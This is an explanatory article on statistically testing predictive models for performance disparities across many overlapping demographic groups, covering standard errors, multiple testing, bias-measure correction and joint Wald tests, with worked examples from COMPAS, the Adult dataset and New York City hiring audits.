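# Testing for performance disparities across many groups at once

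## Group results, disparities and sampling error

A predictive model can be right more often for some groups of people than for others. Auditors look for such differences by running the model on test cases with known outcomes, grouping the cases by attributes such as sex, age and ethnicity, and comparing the groups' results. The results nearly always differ a little. Part of the difference may come from the model, and part comes from chance in which cases ended up in the test set. Elementary statistics can separate the two fairly well when there are two or three large groups, but this is harder with dozens of groups, many of them small. One response is a joint test of the hypothesis that no group differs. It uses the same ideas as a test on one group, so we begin with that simpler case.

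Much of the literature tries out its methods on the same public data. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial score from 1 to 10, made by the company Northpointe, that US courts use to judge how likely a defendant is to reoffend. As ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains, the news organisation obtained the scores that Broward County, Florida, gave in 2013 and 2014 and matched them to later criminal records. It had two years of follow-up for 7,214 people. If a score of 5 or more counts as a prediction that the person will reoffend, its published counts give these accuracies:

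| Group | People | Correct predictions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 3,696 | 2,359 | 63.8% |
| White defendants | 2,454 | 1,644 | 67.0% |
| All other defendants | 1,064 | 713 | 67.0% |
| Everyone | 7,214 | 4,716 | 65.4% |

Black defendants come out about three points below the rest. Is that gap real, in the sense that it would persist if the county scored a far larger number of similar people? (The numbers serve better as a worked example than as a verdict on COMPAS, because Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important error in the construction of the two-year files.)

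### Metric and disparity

A metric, written M, is any quantity that an auditor can compute case by case and then average. For accuracy, M equals 1 when the prediction is right and 0 when it is wrong, so its average is the share of correct predictions. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, define the disparity of a group G as

e(G) = E[M | G] − θ

Here E[M | G] is the true average of the metric over all the cases in the group that the model might be applied to, and θ is the reference value, which can be a fixed number, the overall average or another group's average. The auditor can't observe e(G) directly, so they estimate it by replacing the true average with the average over the group's test cases, and they estimate θ the same way if it is unknown. The estimated disparity in accuracy for Black defendants is −3.2 percentage points when White defendants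 are the reference, and about half that when the overall average is.

A different metric can give a very different result. To study false positives, the auditor narrows each group to people who did not reoffend and sets M to 1 when the score was 5 or more. The average is then 45% for Black defendants and 23% for White defendants, a gap of over 21 points, compared with three for accuracy. Among people who did reoffend, COMPAS rated 48% of the White defendants and 28% of the Black defendants low-risk. These two gaps run in opposite directions, so they largely offset each other in the accuracy column. Northpointe defended its product with another metric, the share of people with high scores who go on to reoffend, which was 63% for Black defendants and 59% for White defendants. Which metric matters most is a legal and moral question that no significance test can settle. The statistical method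 is much the same for all of them because, as Cherian and Candès point out, nearly every group definition of fairness fits the formula above.

### Standard error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, assumes that the questions in a language model test are a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. The score on the test set then estimates the score on that population, and a different draw would have given a different estimate. The score therefore has sampling error, even though running the same model on the same questions again would give much the same result. For COMPAS, the unseen population is something like "defendants of this kind, in this county or ones like it". Treating the Broward defendants as a random draw from that population is also an assumption, and a slightly awkward one, because nobody selected them at random.

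The standard error measures how far an estimate typically strays from the true value over repeated draws. For a metric that takes only the values 0 and 1, with average p in a group of n cases, the usual estimate is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

An accuracy of 80% measured on a group of 100 has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. Because the formula takes the square root of the sample size, halving the standard error requires four times as many cases. In the COMPAS table, the standard errors are about 0.8 points for Black defendants, 0.9 for White defendants and 1.4 for everyone else. The standard error of the difference between two separate groups is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, which is 1.2 points for the Black–White comparison. The observed gap of 3.2 points is about 2.6 times this standard error.

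All this assumes that the cases are independent draws. When they come in clusters, the formula can be badly wrong. For DROP, a reading test in which many questions share one passage, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points after accounting for clustering, compared with 0.44 from the simple formula.

### Testing a single group

If the reference value is a fixed 85%, the group of 100 with 80% accuracy has an estimated disparity of −5 points. The null hypothesis is that the true disparity is zero, meaning that the model's true accuracy in this group is 85% and the shortfall is due to sampling error. Dividing the estimate by its standard error of 4 points gives a test statistic of −5/4 = −1.25.

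The p-value is the probability of getting a statistic at least this far from zero if the null hypothesis is true. It is about 0.21 here and about 0.01 for the Black–White gap in accuracy. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, add to this definition that every other assumption behind the calculation must also hold, including that the cases are independent and that the analyst did not pick this comparison because it looked striking. A small p-value may mean that one of those assumptions failed. The p-value is also not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, although people with statistical training often read it that way. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found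 misreadings of this sort among students, clinicians, researchers and teachers of statistical methods.

The auditor chooses a cut-off before seeing the data, usually 5%, and rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below it. With a 5% cut-off, this is the same as rejecting when the statistic is more than 1.96 from zero. The cut-off is called the nominal level, and it is the rate of false rejections the auditor is aiming for. The size of the test is the actual rate of rejections when the null hypothesis is true. The two differ because 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, which only approximates the distribution of an average over 100 cases. For 100 cases and a true accuracy of 85%, an exact binomial calculation gives a size of 6.7%.

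A confidence interval gives the same information in a more useful form. The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, here −12.8 to +2.8 points. It contains exactly the disparities that the test would not reject at the 5% level, so it includes zero whenever the test fails to reject. If the size is right, 95% of intervals built this way will contain the true disparity in the long run. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated evaluations with true accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and found that at 100 cases the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, an average size of 7.5%.

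The formula fails when a model gets every case right, because the standard error is then zero and the interval shrinks to a point, even if the group has only 20 members. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, among other methods. It tests each possible accuracy using the standard error that accuracy would imply. For 20 correct answers out of 20, the interval runs from 84% to 100%, which is far more believable for so few cases.

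Power is the probability that the test detects a disparity of a given size when one exists. Suppose the group's true accuracy is 80%, against the reference of 85%. By the normal approximation, a test at the 5% level detects this five-point shortfall about 24% of the time with 100 cases, 80% of the time with 500, and 98% of the time with 1,000.

Some groups are too small for a test to detect a disparity. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculate the minimum group size for comparing a model's rates of favourable decisions. If the model turns down 90% of the whole population, a group needs at least 35 members before the data can establish that it is at a disadvantage, even if the model turns down every one of them. This is because 35 refusals in a row, each with probability 0.9, have probability 0.9³⁵, or about 2.5%, which is the most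 that a two-sided 5% test allows on one side.

Many audits ignore the standard error and compare the raw disparity with a fixed threshold, such as ten points. This treats a group of 10 like a group of 10,000. Ferrara (2026) writes in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that this causes false alarms in small groups and missed disparities in large ones.

### How fast groups multiply

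The table above has three groups, but most auditors would test more. A model may treat women and young people acceptably on average and still treat young women badly. The COMPAS file records two sexes, three age bands and six ethnic categories, which makes 2 × 3 × 6 = 36 full intersections, such as Hispanic women over 45. An auditor who cares about that group probably also cares about Hispanic women of all ages, and about women as a whole. Ferrara and colleagues audit all three levels, with 11 groups defined by one attribute, 36 by two and 36 by three, for a total of 83. The total can also be calculated by giving each attribute an extra option, "any", and leaving out the combination that means everyone: 3 × 4 × 7 − 1 = 83. A fourth attribute with four categories would raise the total to 419.

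Dividing the same data into more intersections leaves fewer people in each. The 36 intersections average about 200 people each, but Black and White defendants account for 6,150 of the 7,214 people. The other 1,064 are divided among 24 intersections, an average of 44 each. At 67% accuracy, a group of 44 has a standard error of 7 points, so a test on it would detect a true shortfall of ten points less than one time in three. The groups also overlap. Each Black woman under 25 belongs to seven of the 83 groups, for example, so the groups' results tend to be correlated, and any method that pools them has to allow for that.

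Deciding which differences among the table's 83 rows are real involves several questions, each of which needs its own kind of evidence. The most basic is whether there is any disparity, or whether all 83 values of e(G) could be zero. A joint test addresses this question, but a rejection does not show which groups have a disparity. Answering that second question means flagging particular groups, and with so many candidates, some flags will be wrong by chance.

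The remaining question is whether large disparities can be ruled out. It is easy to confuse with the first question, partly because papers use "certificate" in different senses. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a "certificate of fairness" when the joint test fails to reject, which can happen simply because the groups are small. Cherian and Candès certify a group only when the data support a bound on its disparity. They hold certificates to a stricter standard of error than flags because they consider a false certificate more harmful than a false flag.

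## Why separate checks of each group mislead

If an auditor tests 83 groups separately and reports every group with a p-value below 5%, the 5% false-positive rate applies to each test alone, so the full list is far more likely than that to contain at least one false positive. Reporting the largest gap without testing doesn't help, because chance inflates that gap too.

### False alarms

Suppose a model has no disparity in any of K groups, and that no person belongs to more than one group, so that the tests are independent. Each test avoids a false rejection with probability 0.95, and all K avoid one with probability 0.95ᴷ. The chance of at least one false rejection is therefore

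1 − 0.95ᴷ

which is 40% for 10 groups and 64% for 20. Statisticians call the probability of at least one false rejection among all the groups tested the family-wise error rate. These figures assume that each test has a true size of 5%. At the 6.7% found earlier for groups of 100 cases with 85% accuracy, the rate for 20 groups is 75%.

The formula doesn't hold exactly for overlapping groups such as the 83 in the COMPAS file, but the expected number of false rejections is still 83 × 0.05, or about four. Overlap mainly makes false rejections cluster. One unlucky sample of Black women under 25 can produce several false rejections that appear to confirm each other.

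The number of groups can be much larger than 83. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) count 2,592 by combining three yes-or-no attributes with three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and 12 nationalities. One test they propose declares a model unfair if any group's accuracy is significantly below a fixed standard. It uses a one-sided 5% test for each group and, they acknowledge, ignores multiple testing. If every group's true accuracy were exactly at the standard, about 130 of the 2,592 groups would fail by chance. A stricter cut-off for each test can reduce the family-wise error rate to 5%, but it also reduces the power to detect groups that are truly below the standard.

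### The gap between best and worst

Now suppose that every group has 100 cases and a true accuracy of 80%, so the standard error is 4 points. The normal approximation gives these figures:

| Number of groups | Chance of at least one false alarm | Expected gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 5 points |
| 5 | 23% | 9 points |
| 10 | 40% | 12 points |
| 20 | 64% | 15 points |
| 50 | 92% | 18 points |
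| 100 | 99% | 20 points |

With 20 groups, the best one scores about 87.5% on average and the worst about 72.5%, even though the model is equally accurate for all of them. If the auditor compares those two as though they had chosen the pair in advance, a 15-point gap gives a p-value below 0.01. When group sizes vary, the small groups tend to rank near the top or bottom because their results vary most.

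The gap between best and worst is a popular way to boil a table down to one number, but there are others. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six of them:

| Summary measure | What it calculates |
|---|---|
| Max–min difference | Best group's result minus the worst's |
| Max–min ratio | Best group's result divided by the worst's |
| Max absolute difference | Largest distance of any group from the average |
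| Mean absolute deviation | Average distance of the groups from their average |
| Variance | Average squared distance, dividing by K − 1 |
| Generalised entropy index | An index of inequality borrowed from economics |

Microsoft's Fairlearn toolkit offers the first two, and IBM's AI Fairness 360 and LinkedIn's LiFT use the entropy index. Lum and colleagues found no one using the variance for this purpose and added it because its error has a simple formula.

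All six measures overstate disparity on average. When the groups are truly equal, each measure's true value is the lowest possible, so sampling error can only push it up. When the groups differ, sampling error can narrow or widen the gaps, but on average it widens them. Lum and colleagues prove this for the mean absolute deviation and the max absolute difference using Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of an absolute value is at least the absolute value of the average. In their simulations, which divided 5,000 people equally among 5 to 150 groups, all six measures came out too high, and the excess grew with the number of groups. A model whose accuracy varied equally by age and by language would therefore look less fair by language if there were 40 languages and 15 age bands.

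### Correcting the variance

Write Yₖ for the observed result of group k, μₖ for its true result and σₖ for its standard error. If the groups' errors are independent, then

E[Var(Y)] = Var(μ) + (1/K) Σ σₖ²

The observed variance exceeds the true variance by the average squared standard error. For the 20 equal groups above, the true variance is zero and the expected observed variance is 0.04² = 0.0016, a standard deviation of 4 points. One remedy is to estimate this excess and subtract it, reporting zero if the result is negative. William Cochran introduced this estimator in 1954, and researchers who combine results from many medical or social studies have long used it to estimate how much the studies truly differ.

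An auditor also wants an interval around the corrected figure, and the usual tool is the bootstrap. It draws a new sample of the same size from each group's own test cases, with replacement, recalculates the variance, and repeats this many times. The middle 95% of the answers form the interval. Lum and colleagues show that this goes badly wrong here. The observed accuracies already contain one round of sampling error, and resampling adds a second. For a metric that takes only the values 0 and 1, the variance of a resampled group average is

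2μₖ(1 − μₖ)/nₖ − μₖ(1 − μₖ)/nₖ²

which is nearly twice the original μₖ(1 − μₖ)/nₖ. The ordinary correction removes only one of the two rounds, so the whole interval sits too high. Their "double-corrected" estimator subtracts the larger amount from the variance of each bootstrap sample, using the resampled accuracy in place of the unknown μₖ.

They tested it on 100 simulated groups that shared about 5,000 people. The groups had either 50 members each or between 10 and 90, and true accuracies of either 80% throughout or anything from 10% to 90%. Over 1,000 repetitions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true variance this often:

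| Simulated groups | No correction | Single correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sizes, equal accuracy | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal sizes, equal accuracy | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Equal sizes, unequal accuracy | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal sizes, unequal accuracy | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

The top two rows should worry an auditor because the uncorrected intervals excluded the true value every time, even though the model performed equally well for all groups.

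The correction also changed the result on real data. Lum and colleagues used the Adult income dataset, which has 48,842 records from the 1994 US census database, to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained a model on 70% of the records and got 87.3% accuracy on the rest. They compared five racial groups and eight age bands. White people made up 86% of the test set, American Indian and Eskimo people 0.9%, and people over 85 only 0.1%, or about 15 individuals. For the true positive rate, the share of high earners whom the model identifies, the uncorrected intervals excluded zero for both race and age, which suggested a clear disparity. The double-corrected intervals included zero for both. This doesn't show that the model finds high earners equally well in every group. The rate for people over 85 is based only on the high earners among those 15 or so people, too few for almost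 any result to contradict equality.

### Steadying a noisy table

A corrected variance describes the whole table, but an auditor may also want a better estimate for each row. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) uses test sets of 5,000 hospital admissions of people with diabetes. One set included 620 women over 80, but only six of them were Hispanic. Nearly half of the 32 groups by race, age and sex had fewer than 25 patients. Auditors often leave such groups out or merge them into "other".

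Herlihy and colleagues estimate all the rows together. Their regression starts every group at a common level and adds an adjustment for each of its attributes, such as being Hispanic or over 80, and another for that exact combination. It can also adjust for background facts such as earlier hospital visits. A fitting method called the lasso penalizes each adjustment in proportion to its size, so an adjustment stays in the model only if it improves the fit enough to outweigh its penalty. With no penalty, the regression reproduces the raw table, and with a very heavy one it gives every group the same average. The penalty that gives the best predictions on held-out data usually lies between these extremes. Estimates for large groups then stay close to those groups' own results, while the estimate for the six Hispanic women over 80 depends heavily on other patients who share some of their attributes.

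To measure the gain, Herlihy and colleagues treated a pool of 73,988 admissions as the truth and drew 20 test sets from it. The regression's estimates were substantially closer to the truth than the raw rates, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should. Two older, simpler methods, which pull every result towards the overall average, gave estimates of similar accuracy.

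The gain depends on groups with shared attributes having similar results, or at least on most of the adjustments for exact combinations being small. If the model fails Hispanic women over 80 in a way that it doesn't fail other Hispanic patients or other women, six cases are too few to outweigh the penalty, and the problem won't show in the smoothed table. The method therefore works worst for the unusual intersections that many audits are meant to find.

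It also assumes that cases are independent. Herlihy and colleagues applied it to speech recognition systems, using 4,282 audio snippets from only 105 speakers. When they treated the snippets as independent, they found strong evidence (p < 0.001) that the effects of race and gender were not simply additive. That evidence disappeared when they first averaged the results for each speaker, although race and gender each still had an effect.

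### Patterns that no single test finds

Separate tests also miss real disparities. Suppose that 20 groups have 100 cases each and the reference value is 80%, but the model's true accuracy is 84% in ten of the groups and 76% in the other ten. A test on one group detects a four-point disparity only 17% of the time, so the auditor can expect to flag three or four groups, compared with one if there were no disparities. If the auditor tightens the cut-off to keep the family-wise error rate at 5%, each group's chance of detection drops to about 2%, and the audit flags no groups roughly two times in three. A joint test on the same data combines the evidence from all 20 groups and would detect that disparities exist about three-quarters of the time.

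A significant result for one group and a nonsignificant result for another don't show that the model treats the two groups differently, though readers of a table of p-values often conclude that they do. In the COMPAS data, accuracy for White defendants differs significantly from accuracy for Black defendants (p ≈ 0.01), and accuracy for the "all other" group just misses significance in the same comparison (p ≈ 0.053). But accuracy is the same for White defendants and the "all other" group, 67.0%. The p-values differ because the data include 2,454 White defendants and only 1,064 people in the "all other" group. To find out whether two groups differ, the auditor has to test the difference between them.

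### What broad groups hide

Reporting only a few broad groups would ease most of these problems, with fewer false alarms, smaller standard errors and a smaller gap from noise, but it can hide disparities within those groups. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which a population has equal numbers of Black men, Black women, White men and White women, and a classifier approves all the Black men and White women and nobody else. It approves 50% of each sex and 50% of each race, so a report by sex and by race shows no disparity, although Black women and White men are never approved.

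Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. It can happen without anyone intending it, and they saw similar violations when they applied standard learning methods to real datasets. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey of the field, experiments from 2019 showed that even common algorithms for making models fairer often equalise results across broad groups but leave substantial disparities where those groups intersect.

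An audit has to limit which groups it checks. Kearns and colleagues point out that the people a classifier gets wrong are themselves a subgroup, with an accuracy of zero, so no imperfect model could pass a check of every possible subgroup. They therefore consider only groups that fairly simple rules can define from the protected attributes. They also multiply each disparity by the group's share of the population, which keeps tiny groups from dominating the audit.

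Himmelreich and colleagues object to that weighting. If the largest acceptable weighted disparity is 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population has no protection, because the model can be wrong about every member and still pass. The weighting also discourages data collection. If accuracy is 15% for a group and 85% overall, the group's weighted disparity is 0.007 when it makes up 1% of the data and 0.14 when it makes up 20%, so gathering more data on the group makes the same model look less fair. These are good reasons to keep small groups in the audit at full weight, but auditors then have to deal with the sampling error in those groups' results.

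### How current documents report groups

Employers in New York City may use an automated hiring tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out what the audit must include. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor must calculate the selection rate of each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each intersection of the two. The auditor must also divide each rate by that of the most selected category to get an impact ratio. The employer must publish these figures with the number of applicants in each category. The rule doesn't require confidence intervals or a joint test across categories. It allows an employer to use test data when there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, but it doesn't define that phrase.

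Dividing by the highest observed rate has the same problem as comparing the best and worst groups. The highest of 14 rates is probably high partly by luck, which lowers every other group's ratio. The auditor may leave out of the ratios any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, but a group's share of the data is a poor guide to its sampling error. In one of the Department's examples, which has only 168 applicants, a group of four people is too large to exclude.

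Its other main example has 2,571 applicants in 14 intersectional groups. US federal guidelines generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, and only Native American or Alaska Native women fall below that line, at 0.79. The tool selected seven of the 17 women in this group. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90.

The example's counts allow further tests. White men have the highest selection rate, 52.2%. Separate tests against them flag Black men, at 42.0% (p ≈ 0.01), and Hispanic women, at 43.2% (p ≈ 0.04). But the variance of the 14 rates is 0.0013, while the average squared standard error is 0.0034, so the variance estimate with Lum and colleagues' single correction is zero. A joint test of equal rates gives a p-value of about 0.26. The two flags are therefore weak evidence against the tool, though 2,571 applicants across 14 groups are also too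 few to rule out disparities.

AI companies' own reports on their models give less detail by group. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, includes a standard test of demographic bias, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. One question asks whether a 78-year-old or a 22-year-old was forgetful, with and without the information needed to answer. The questions cover attributes such as age, race, gender, disability and socioeconomic status, but the card pools the results. Mythos 5.1 answers 89.9% of questions correctly when the information is given and 100% when it is missing and the right answer is "unknown". Its bias scores in the two cases are −0.91% and 0.03%. A positive score means that errors lean towards stereotypes and a negative score means that they lean away, so opposite leanings on age and race could cancel out. The card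 gives no margins of error or group sizes for the bias results, although it gives margins of error for many other safety tests, such as 99.90% ± 0.15% for harmless responses on child safety.

The card treats languages similarly. Fable 5.1 averages 94.0% on a knowledge test in 42 languages, from French and German to Yoruba and Chichewa. The average would be the same if forty languages scored 95.5% and two scored 64%. In an earlier card, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic aimed to measure the gap between English and languages with less training data, which would be more useful to a Yoruba speaker.

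OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 devotes less than a page to bias and includes a single evaluation of "first-person fairness", meaning fairness towards the chatbot's own users. A full table of results for such a test could be very large. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* covers six models and 66 tasks, allowing 396 comparisons between two genders, without counting comparisons by race. If gender made no difference anywhere, testing each comparison at the 5% significance level would still produce about 20 significant results.

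The risk of false alarms is a better reason to publish the table of group results with group sizes and intervals than to publish only averages. A joint test produces a single p-value, which doesn't show that the gap between Black and White men in the New York example was ten points, or which group did better. An employer needs both facts to decide what to fix. Outsiders can also run a joint test from the table, as they can with the New York counts, but they can't recover the group results from a pooled score.

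## Ways to write the null of no disparity

The null hypothesis of the joint test on the New York counts was that all 14 selection rates were equal. An auditor could instead have tested whether every rate met a fixed standard, matched the overall rate, or matched the rate for White men. Each of these is a null of no disparity, and the choice between them affects which groups an audit flags, how many degrees of freedom the test has, and sometimes whether it rejects the null.

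| What each group's average must equal | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|
| A fixed number c | μₖ = c for every group k |
| The overall average | μₖ = μ̄ for every group k |
| A chosen reference group r | μₖ = μᵣ for every group k |
| Every other group | μⱼ = μₖ for every pair of groups |
| Everyone outside the group | μₖ = μ₋ₖ for every group k |

Here μₖ is the true average of the metric in group k, μ̄ is the average over the whole population, and μ₋ₖ is the average over everyone who is not in group k.

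All five forms of the null are in use. For a method whose predicted ranges should contain the true value 90% of the time, Cherian and Candès compare each group with a fixed target of 90%. For COMPAS, they compare each group with the overall average. *Testing Group Fairness via Optimal Transport Projections* (Si, Murthy and colleagues, 2021) uses a null in which every group equals one reference group. *Interpretable Assessment of Fairness During Model Evaluation* (2020) compares every pair of groups. Ferrara and colleagues compare each group with everyone outside it, which they call common practice.

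If the groups are disjoint and cover everyone, the last four versions are logically equivalent. When all the groups have the same average, that is also the overall average and the average outside any group. The reverse also holds, because of the identity

μₖ − μ̄ = (1 − πₖ)(μₖ − μ₋ₖ)

where πₖ is the group's share of the population. A group that matches everyone outside it therefore matches the overall average too, and if every group does so, they all match each other.

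The fixed-number version is stricter. A model that is 60% accurate for every group has no disparity between groups, but it fails a 65% standard for all of them. Testing whether groups equal each other also differs from testing whether they equal the overall average when the groups don't cover everyone. Suppose an auditor compares two groups, each with 70% accuracy, and leaves out people of unknown ethnicity, for whom accuracy is 50%. The two groups have equal accuracy, but both are above the overall average.

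### One null, several tests

Logically equivalent nulls can lead to different tests. The next table applies four of the versions to the COMPAS accuracies of 63.8% for Black defendants, 67.0% for White defendants and 67.0% for all others. The 65% standard is only an illustration. Each cell gives the estimated disparity in percentage points and the p-value of a separate test.

| Reference value | Black | White | All others | Joint p-value |
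|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 65% | −1.2 (0.14) | +2.0 (0.04) | +2.0 (0.16) | 0.036 |
| Overall average | −1.5 (0.005) | +1.6 (0.04) | +1.6 (0.22) | 0.018 |
| White defendants | −3.2 (0.01) | – | 0.0 (0.99) | 0.018 |
| Everyone outside the group | −3.2 (0.005) | +2.5 (0.04) | +1.9 (0.22) | 0.018 |

Separate tests at the 5% level flag only Black defendants when White defendants are the reference. When each group is compared with the overall average, the tests flag Black defendants as below it and White defendants as above it. When each group is compared with the 65% standard, they flag only White defendants, for whom the model does better than required.

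The rows for the overall average and for everyone outside the group have the same p-values because, for given group sizes, the identity above multiplies both the disparity and its standard error by 1 − πₖ. This requires a standard error that accounts for the group's own contribution to the overall average. Ferrara and colleagues note that switching between these two references usually changes little, especially for small groups. Using the overall average instead of everyone outside the group shrinks the disparity by a hundredth for a group that makes up 1% of the population, but by about half for Black defendants, who are 51% of the COMPAS file. The difference matters if the auditor compares the disparity with a threshold in percentage points.

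The joint p-value is the same in the last three rows because it comes from a Wald statistic, which allows for the correlations between the estimated disparities. Sattler and Zimmermann (2023) prove this in general in *Choice of the hypothesis matrix for using the Wald-type-statistic*. They write the null for three groups as a matrix in which each row is one equality. The rows can be the three pairwise differences, the three deviations from the groups' mean, or two of the pairwise differences. The Wald statistic is identical for all three matrices, so they recommend the one with the fewest rows. In their largest simulation with two groups, using a single row cut the time for 5,000 calculations from nearly two hours to 45 seconds.

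Other joint statistics lack this property. The ANOVA-type statistic divides the sum of the squared differences by the sum of their variances, ignoring correlations. Its large-sample distribution gives a p-value for the COMPAS accuracies of 0.11 with White defendants as the reference group, 0.01 with Black defendants and 0.17 with all others. All three tests have the same null, but only the second rejects it. *Choice of the hypothesis matrix for using the Anova-type-statistic* (2024) shows how to shorten a given list of equalities without changing this test's decision, but the auditor still has to choose the list and should do so before seeing the results.

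### What the test takes as given

Even with a Wald test, the choice of reference group affects the reported table, because each disparity in it is measured from that group. *Harnessing Data to Assess Equity of Care by Race, Ethnicity and Language*, an audit of hospital care, uses non-Hispanic White patients, who were likely to provide the most data and were the most advantaged population. It rejects the total population because its make-up shifts over time, and the group with the best results because that group was likely to be small for some diagnoses and could skew the comparison.

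Choosing a reference group for convenience is not neutral, however. *Cross-sectional Comparison of Disparities by Race Using White vs Hispanic as Reference*, a study of children referred for speech therapy, warns that White people often become the reference group by default, either because they are the majority of the sample or because of researchers' implicit bias. White people's results can then look like the standard that other groups should meet.

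No significance test can settle which metric and groups to use. *Value Judgments in Measuring Health Inequalities* (2010) describes a dispute over whether the World Health Organization should measure inequality across all individuals or between social groups, and argues that any measure of inequality depends on a prior decision about what ought to count. *Discounting Health Grades for Disparity*, on Wisconsin's 2021 health report card, makes the same point about reference values and about weighting groups by population. Si and colleagues write that philosophical, sociological or legal constraints usually drive the choice of fairness definition in audits.

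### Counting the independent equalities

The degrees of freedom are the number of independent equalities in the null. Comparing K disjoint groups with each other gives K − 1 degrees of freedom, because once every other group equals the first, the remaining equalities follow. The 14 groups in the New York example form 91 pairs, but the null has only 13 degrees of freedom.

Using the overall average as the reference also gives K − 1 degrees of freedom. The K disparities, weighted by group size, always average to zero, so the last one follows from the rest. A fixed reference value gives K degrees of freedom, because each group could miss the standard independently. The 65% row in the COMPAS table therefore has three degrees of freedom, while the other rows have two. This difference can change the result, since a statistic of 7 gives p = 0.03 with two degrees of freedom and p = 0.07 with three.

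Some definitions of fairness, such as equalised odds, require equality on two metrics. Equalised odds requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates, which gives 2(K − 1) degrees of freedom. *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (2025) tests this for Black and White people with two one-sided tests, each at the 2.5% level to keep the overall rate of false rejections at 5%. It finds a violation in every model it examines. Separate tests can miss evidence that is spread over both rates. If the gap in each rate is 2.0 standard errors, neither gap is significant in a two-sided test at the 2.5% level, where the cut-off is 2.24, but a joint test with two degrees of freedom gives p = 0.018.

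Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2023), in *Equal Confusion Fairness*, propose a stricter null, that the whole confusion matrix is the same for every group. For a yes-or-no prediction, the matrix has four cells: true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. Their shares add up to 100%, so three are free to vary, and the null for K groups has 3(K − 1) degrees of freedom. For the 36 full intersections in the COMPAS file, that would be 105, compared with 70 for equalised odds and 35 for accuracy alone.

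Gursoy and Kakadiaris argue that fairness has no value-free definition, and that testing the whole confusion matrix prevents developers from cherry-picking a metric on which their model looks good. But this null also requires the groups to have the same base rate, here the share of people who actually reoffend, because the matrix's three free shares depend on the base rate as well as the two error rates. In ProPublica's counts, the base rate is 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants. A model that predicted every case correctly would still violate the null, because it would have a larger share of true positives among Black defendants.

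### When groups overlap

Now suppose an audit covers two sexes and two ethnic categories, A and B. The auditor lists the four intersections together with women, men, everyone in A and everyone in B, which makes eight groups. If there are 100 women in A and 300 in B, then

average for women = 0.25 × (women in A) + 0.75 × (women in B)

The averages for men, for A and for B follow from the intersections in the same way. Only four averages are free, so with a fixed reference value the null has four degrees of freedom. If the reference is the overall average, the null has three: one for the gap between the sexes, one for the gap between the ethnic categories, and one for the interaction, which is how much the sex gap differs between A and B.

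The Wald statistic requires the inverse of the covariance matrix, which records how much each estimate varies and how the estimates vary together. The redundancy makes this matrix singular, meaning that it has no inverse, because some combinations of the eight estimates (such as the women's average minus its two weighted parts) never vary.

The simplest remedy is to drop the redundant groups and test only the four intersections. This doesn't weaken the null, because equality across all intersections implies equality across the larger groups made from them. Yang, Cisse and Koyejo (2020) prove this in *Fairness with Overlapping Groups*, and *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (2018) proves a similar result for its own definition. The converse fails, as the gerrymandering example showed. Si and colleagues extend their test to several attributes by taking them one at a time. With two sexes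 and two ethnic categories, that null has two degrees of freedom and omits the interaction, which accounts for the whole disparity in the gerrymandering example.

The auditor can instead keep all eight groups and use a generalised inverse, which inverts the matrix only in the directions in which the estimates vary. The degrees of freedom then equal the number of these directions, which is the rank of the matrix. *Testing Simultaneous Diagonalizability* (2021) sets out this result for Wald tests in general. In this example the rank is four, and the statistic equals the one from the intersections alone.

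If the auditor calculates this statistic correctly but uses the threshold for eight degrees of freedom, a nominal 5% test has a size of only 0.4%, so it will miss many real disparities. If they ignore the covariance matrix and add up the eight squared test statistics as though the groups were independent, the size is about 11% when the four intersections are equally large.

Tang and colleagues prove that their statistic approaches a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per group, but they assume an invertible covariance matrix, which rules out redundant groups. Their COMPAS analysis lists all Black defendants alongside Black men, Black women, separate age bands and the intersections of sex and age, so the theorem doesn't cover a joint test of all the listed groups.

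Software can also get the rank of the covariance matrix wrong. The redundancy is exact in every sample if the auditor treats the group sizes as fixed, but if the matrix also allows for chance in the group sizes, the redundancy is exact only when the groups' averages are equal. Observed averages always differ slightly, so the estimated matrix can look invertible even when the null is true, and the software then inverts it along directions that contain only noise.

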